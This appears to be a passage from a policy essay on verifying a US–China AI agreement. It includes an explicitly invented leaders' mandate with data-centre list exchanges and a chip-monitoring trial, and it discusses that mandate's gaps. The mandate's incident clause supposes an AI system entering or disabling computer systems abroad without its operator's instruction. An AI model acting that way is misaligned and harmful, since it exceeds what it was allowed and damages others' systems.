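Allies and other host countries need a say because some of what inspectors would check is on their territory. The INF Treaty bound only two states, but many of their missiles were based in other countries, whose governments had to consent to inspections. An AI agreement would similarly depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands for records of chips and chip-making machines, and on every country where American or Chinese companies rent large data centres. A rule that applied only in the United States and China would encourage companies to train their models elsewhere.

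### A one-page mandate

Two leaders could start this process without a text negotiated by their officials. The mandate below is an invented example.

1. Within 14 days, each leader will name a chief negotiator, a senior military officer and an engineer. They will meet within 30 days and report to both leaders by 30 September 2027.
2. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system enters, damages or disables a computer system in the other country without its operator's instruction. A government that learns of an incident involving an AI system run on its territory will tell the other within 24 hours.
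3. On 31 March 2027 the governments will exchange lists of civilian data centres on their territory that hold more than 10,000 chips at least as fast as Nvidia's H100. The lists will give each centre's location, owner and power capacity.
4. By 30 June 2027 each government will let the other's engineers attach a network tap to one rack of AI chips at one site. They will test whether they can tell training from other work. The host will run no secret models or data on the rack.

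Interpreters could read this aloud in both languages in a few minutes. One leader would have to bring it, and the other would probably want to change it, but it would not limit what either country may build. The negotiators could add a standard for the trial. For example, the host could run 20 jobs, tossing a coin for each to decide whether it involves training. Visitors who were only guessing would identify 15 or more correctly about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be reasonable evidence that the method worked, though not that it would work against a host trying to disguise its training.

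The mandate's definitions still have serious gaps. A data centre with 50,000 chips slightly slower than the H100 would not appear on either list, which matters because many Chinese companies use domestic chips. Two presidents might miss this gap, though a specialist would notice it. The definition of an incident leaves out model theft and attacks by criminals using a downloaded model. It also lets a government stay silent by claiming that the operator had given an instruction.

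Military data centres, smaller sites and chips rented abroad would remain outside the exchange. The leaders would not have agreed on any limit, on a response to a false list, or on whether a later president had to continue the exchange. American officials might need to change export rules before Chinese engineers could work on the rack, and the site's owner would have to consent or receive a legal order. The dates would at least make early failure visible. If one government had no list to hand over on 31 March, the other would know before revealing anything itself.
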